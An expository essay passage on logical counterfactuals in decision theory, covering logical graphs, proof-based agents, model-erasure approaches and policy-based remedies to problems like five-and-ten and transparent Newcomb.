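It is difficult to avoid contradictions by stopping reasoning early, because the agent's beliefs would then depend on the order of its derivations. In Taylor's world where 1 + 1 = 3, for example, the agent would believe either 2 = 3 or 2 = 4, whichever it happened to derive first.

A commenter on Nesov's post similarly asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. With the method taught in school, you multiply the 3 in 13 by 3 to get 8, then the 1 by 3 to get 3, so the answer is 38. If you add 13 + 13 + 13 instead, you don't need to know 3 × 3, and the answer is 39. The commenter mentioned that multiplying in binary also avoids using 3 × 3.

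Nesov answered by asking, "Which 3*3?" He thinks such a supposition makes sense only if it is about a particular step in a particular system. A pocket calculator that stores 8 as the product of 3 × 3 prints 38 for 13 × 3, and a different calculator may print 39. Both calculators can exist, so neither case is incoherent. But the supposition is now about calculators, and it still doesn't tell us what 13 × 3 itself would be.

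### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make reasoning about impossible choices precise. One uses a graph, with a dot for each fact and arrows for dependence. In an ordinary causal graph, each twin's action has its own dot. To evaluate cooperation, you cut the arrows leading into one twin's action and set it to "cooperate", which leaves the other twin's action unchanged. In a *logical graph*, the program that both twins run also has a dot, with arrows to both actions. If you set the program's output to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and each gets $1,000,000, but if you set it to "defect", each gets $1,000. The idea of changing the program's output instead of one twin's action is central to *updateless decision theory*, and Soares and Fallenstein credit Dai and Yudkowsky with each arriving at it independently.

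The graph gives the right answer once drawn, but nobody has a general method for drawing one. The agent would have to recognise the other twin's program as the same program even if it were written in a different programming language or its text were scrambled. It would also have to know how a change in its own output affects programs that only resemble it, or that belong to people guessing what it will do.

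Probabilities alone do not settle which facts to keep fixed in a counterfactual. In an example from *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would obviously still have landed tails. But if you keep fixed the fact that your guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads. We reject this answer because we know that guesses don't affect how coins land. We have no such knowledge of what depends on what for mathematical statements, and logical induction provides only their probabilities.

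Soares and Fallenstein's other method goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to it. For the twins, no action provably leads to $1,001,000. Cooperating provably leads to the next best outcome, $1,000,000, so the agent cooperates. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 note provably leads to the best outcome, $10.

This method cannot mislead an agent about its own choice. If there were a proof that the agent will not take some action, the agent could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. The agent would then either take that action, which contradicts the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So unless the agent gets the best outcome anyway, no such proof exists, and all the conditionals it finds are genuine.

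The method can misidentify another agent's best option. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", worth 1, when it could have output "Med", worth 2, or "High", worth 3. To find the program's best option, the method first searches for an action that leads to 3, and it may consider "Med" before "High". The program provably never outputs "Med", so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is true by default, and the method wrongly selects "Med". The method also requires determining when no proof exists, which no program can do in general. And because it searches for proofs of definite outcomes, it doesn't work when outcomes depend on chance.

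A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* suggested trusting whichever conditional has the shorter proof. Suppose the millionth digit of π is odd. "If it is even, the agent pays" may have a short proof that follows the agent's program. "If it is even, the agent refuses" is true only because the digit is odd, so its proof has to include the long calculation of the digit. Omega should therefore predict that the agent pays. Dai raised an objection in the thread that is hard to answer. If the digit had a very short calculation, the second conditional could have the shorter proof, and the agent would lose money through no fault of its own.

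*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* finds a further difficulty, which is that the length of a proof does not show whether it reasons from cause to effect or from effect to cause. In its example, a proof assumes that the agent takes a certain action, infers that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded, and concludes that the statement the agent was trying to prove is true. This reasoning is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause, like inferring from a wet street that it has rained. It does not show that taking the action would make the statement true, just as wetting the street would not make it rain.

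### Changing the model instead of the mathematics

Another remedy treats a counterfactual as an altered model. The agent, or somebody studying it, erases part of the model until more than one choice is consistent with the rest, then compares the consistent versions. When choosing between the $5 and $10 notes, the agent could forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some unknown probability *p*. Its average winnings are then $5 × *p* + $10 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes the $10. It never has to suppose that a program gives an output it doesn't give.

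A puzzle with two transparent boxes shows that an agent may also have to erase something it has seen from its model. Box A contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that you would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. You see the million. Since the predictor is never wrong, you are certain to take only box B, and no consistent model contains both the full box and a decision to take both. If you also erase the full box from the model, there are two consistent versions. In one, you take only box B and get $1,000,000. In the other, you take both boxes, but box B is empty and you get $1,000.

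It is hard to decide how much to erase. Suppose that people who take only box B can afterwards choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while people who take both boxes can choose between nothing and $10 million. If you erase the fact that you prefer more money, the model no longer determines what you will choose later, so "taking only box B" has no single value. You can avoid this problem by comparing complete plans that cover all the choices, and the best plan is then to take both boxes and the $10 million. But there is still no general rule for what to erase. It is also unclear whether the agent is supposed to do the erasing or only an outside theorist, since an agent like the robot at the fork can't choose to forget its own program.

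### Suppositions the agent does not know to be false

A simpler proposal allows a supposition whenever the agent does not know it to be false. Somebody who has not factored 3,871 may suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3,871 = 11,613 is not. The inference is correct even if the supposition is false. If they later find that 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, they drop the supposition and whatever depended only on it. Until then, explosion is not a danger, because they lack the fact that would contradict the supposition. Likewise, the robot may suppose that it goes right until it works out that it will go left.

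This criterion matches the way people deliberate, and it applies Hacking's notion of possibility to choices. It does not cover cases where the agent knows too much. An agent that has calculated that the 10,000th digit of π is even is no longer allowed to suppose that it is odd, so it refuses to pay Omega, and anyone who thinks it should pay will reject the criterion. A robot that can predict itself quickly may have only one option left before it has compared any. The criterion also determines only which suppositions are allowed, and the agent still needs a way to work out what would follow from them. Even a robot that doesn't yet know it will go left may have a proof of a misleading conditional about going right.

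### A different program

Taylor's own remedy avoids incoherent worlds by dropping the assumption that the robot would have seen the same program if it had gone right. Its program would have been different, and a robot at this fork whose program outputs "right" is logically possible. The agent should therefore compare whole *policies*, which are rules that assign an action to everything it might observe, and treat its program as depending on the policy.

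Schwarz makes a similar suggestion about a theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which agents reason from mathematical falsehoods about their own decision procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility, since there could be agents who choose A. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that the agent is certain which theory it follows and must keep this fixed in everything it supposes.

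A drawback of this remedy is that the robot must now suppose a different past as well. If it had a different program, its programmers must have written something else, and something must have led them to do so. Many programs output "right" at this fork, and the remedy does not determine which one the robot would have had. In many problems the choice of program makes no difference, but sometimes it does. Suppose the robot has come to the same fork a hundred times and has always found $10 on the left and $5 on the right. It now asks what would happen if it were a robot that goes right despite this experience. The most likely worlds with such a robot may be odd ones, in which, say, the right-hand path usually has $100. The robot would then go right and find $5. Taylor replies that it is even odder to imagine a program built to get the most money that nevertheless picks the $5. That seems correct,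 but the robot could still compare the $10 in its own world with $100 in a very different world.

Taylor's remedy also applies only to impossibilities about the agent itself. A different program would change what the robot does at the fork and what it does when Omega tells it that a digit is even, but no change to the robot, its programmers or their past would make the 10,000th digit of π odd.
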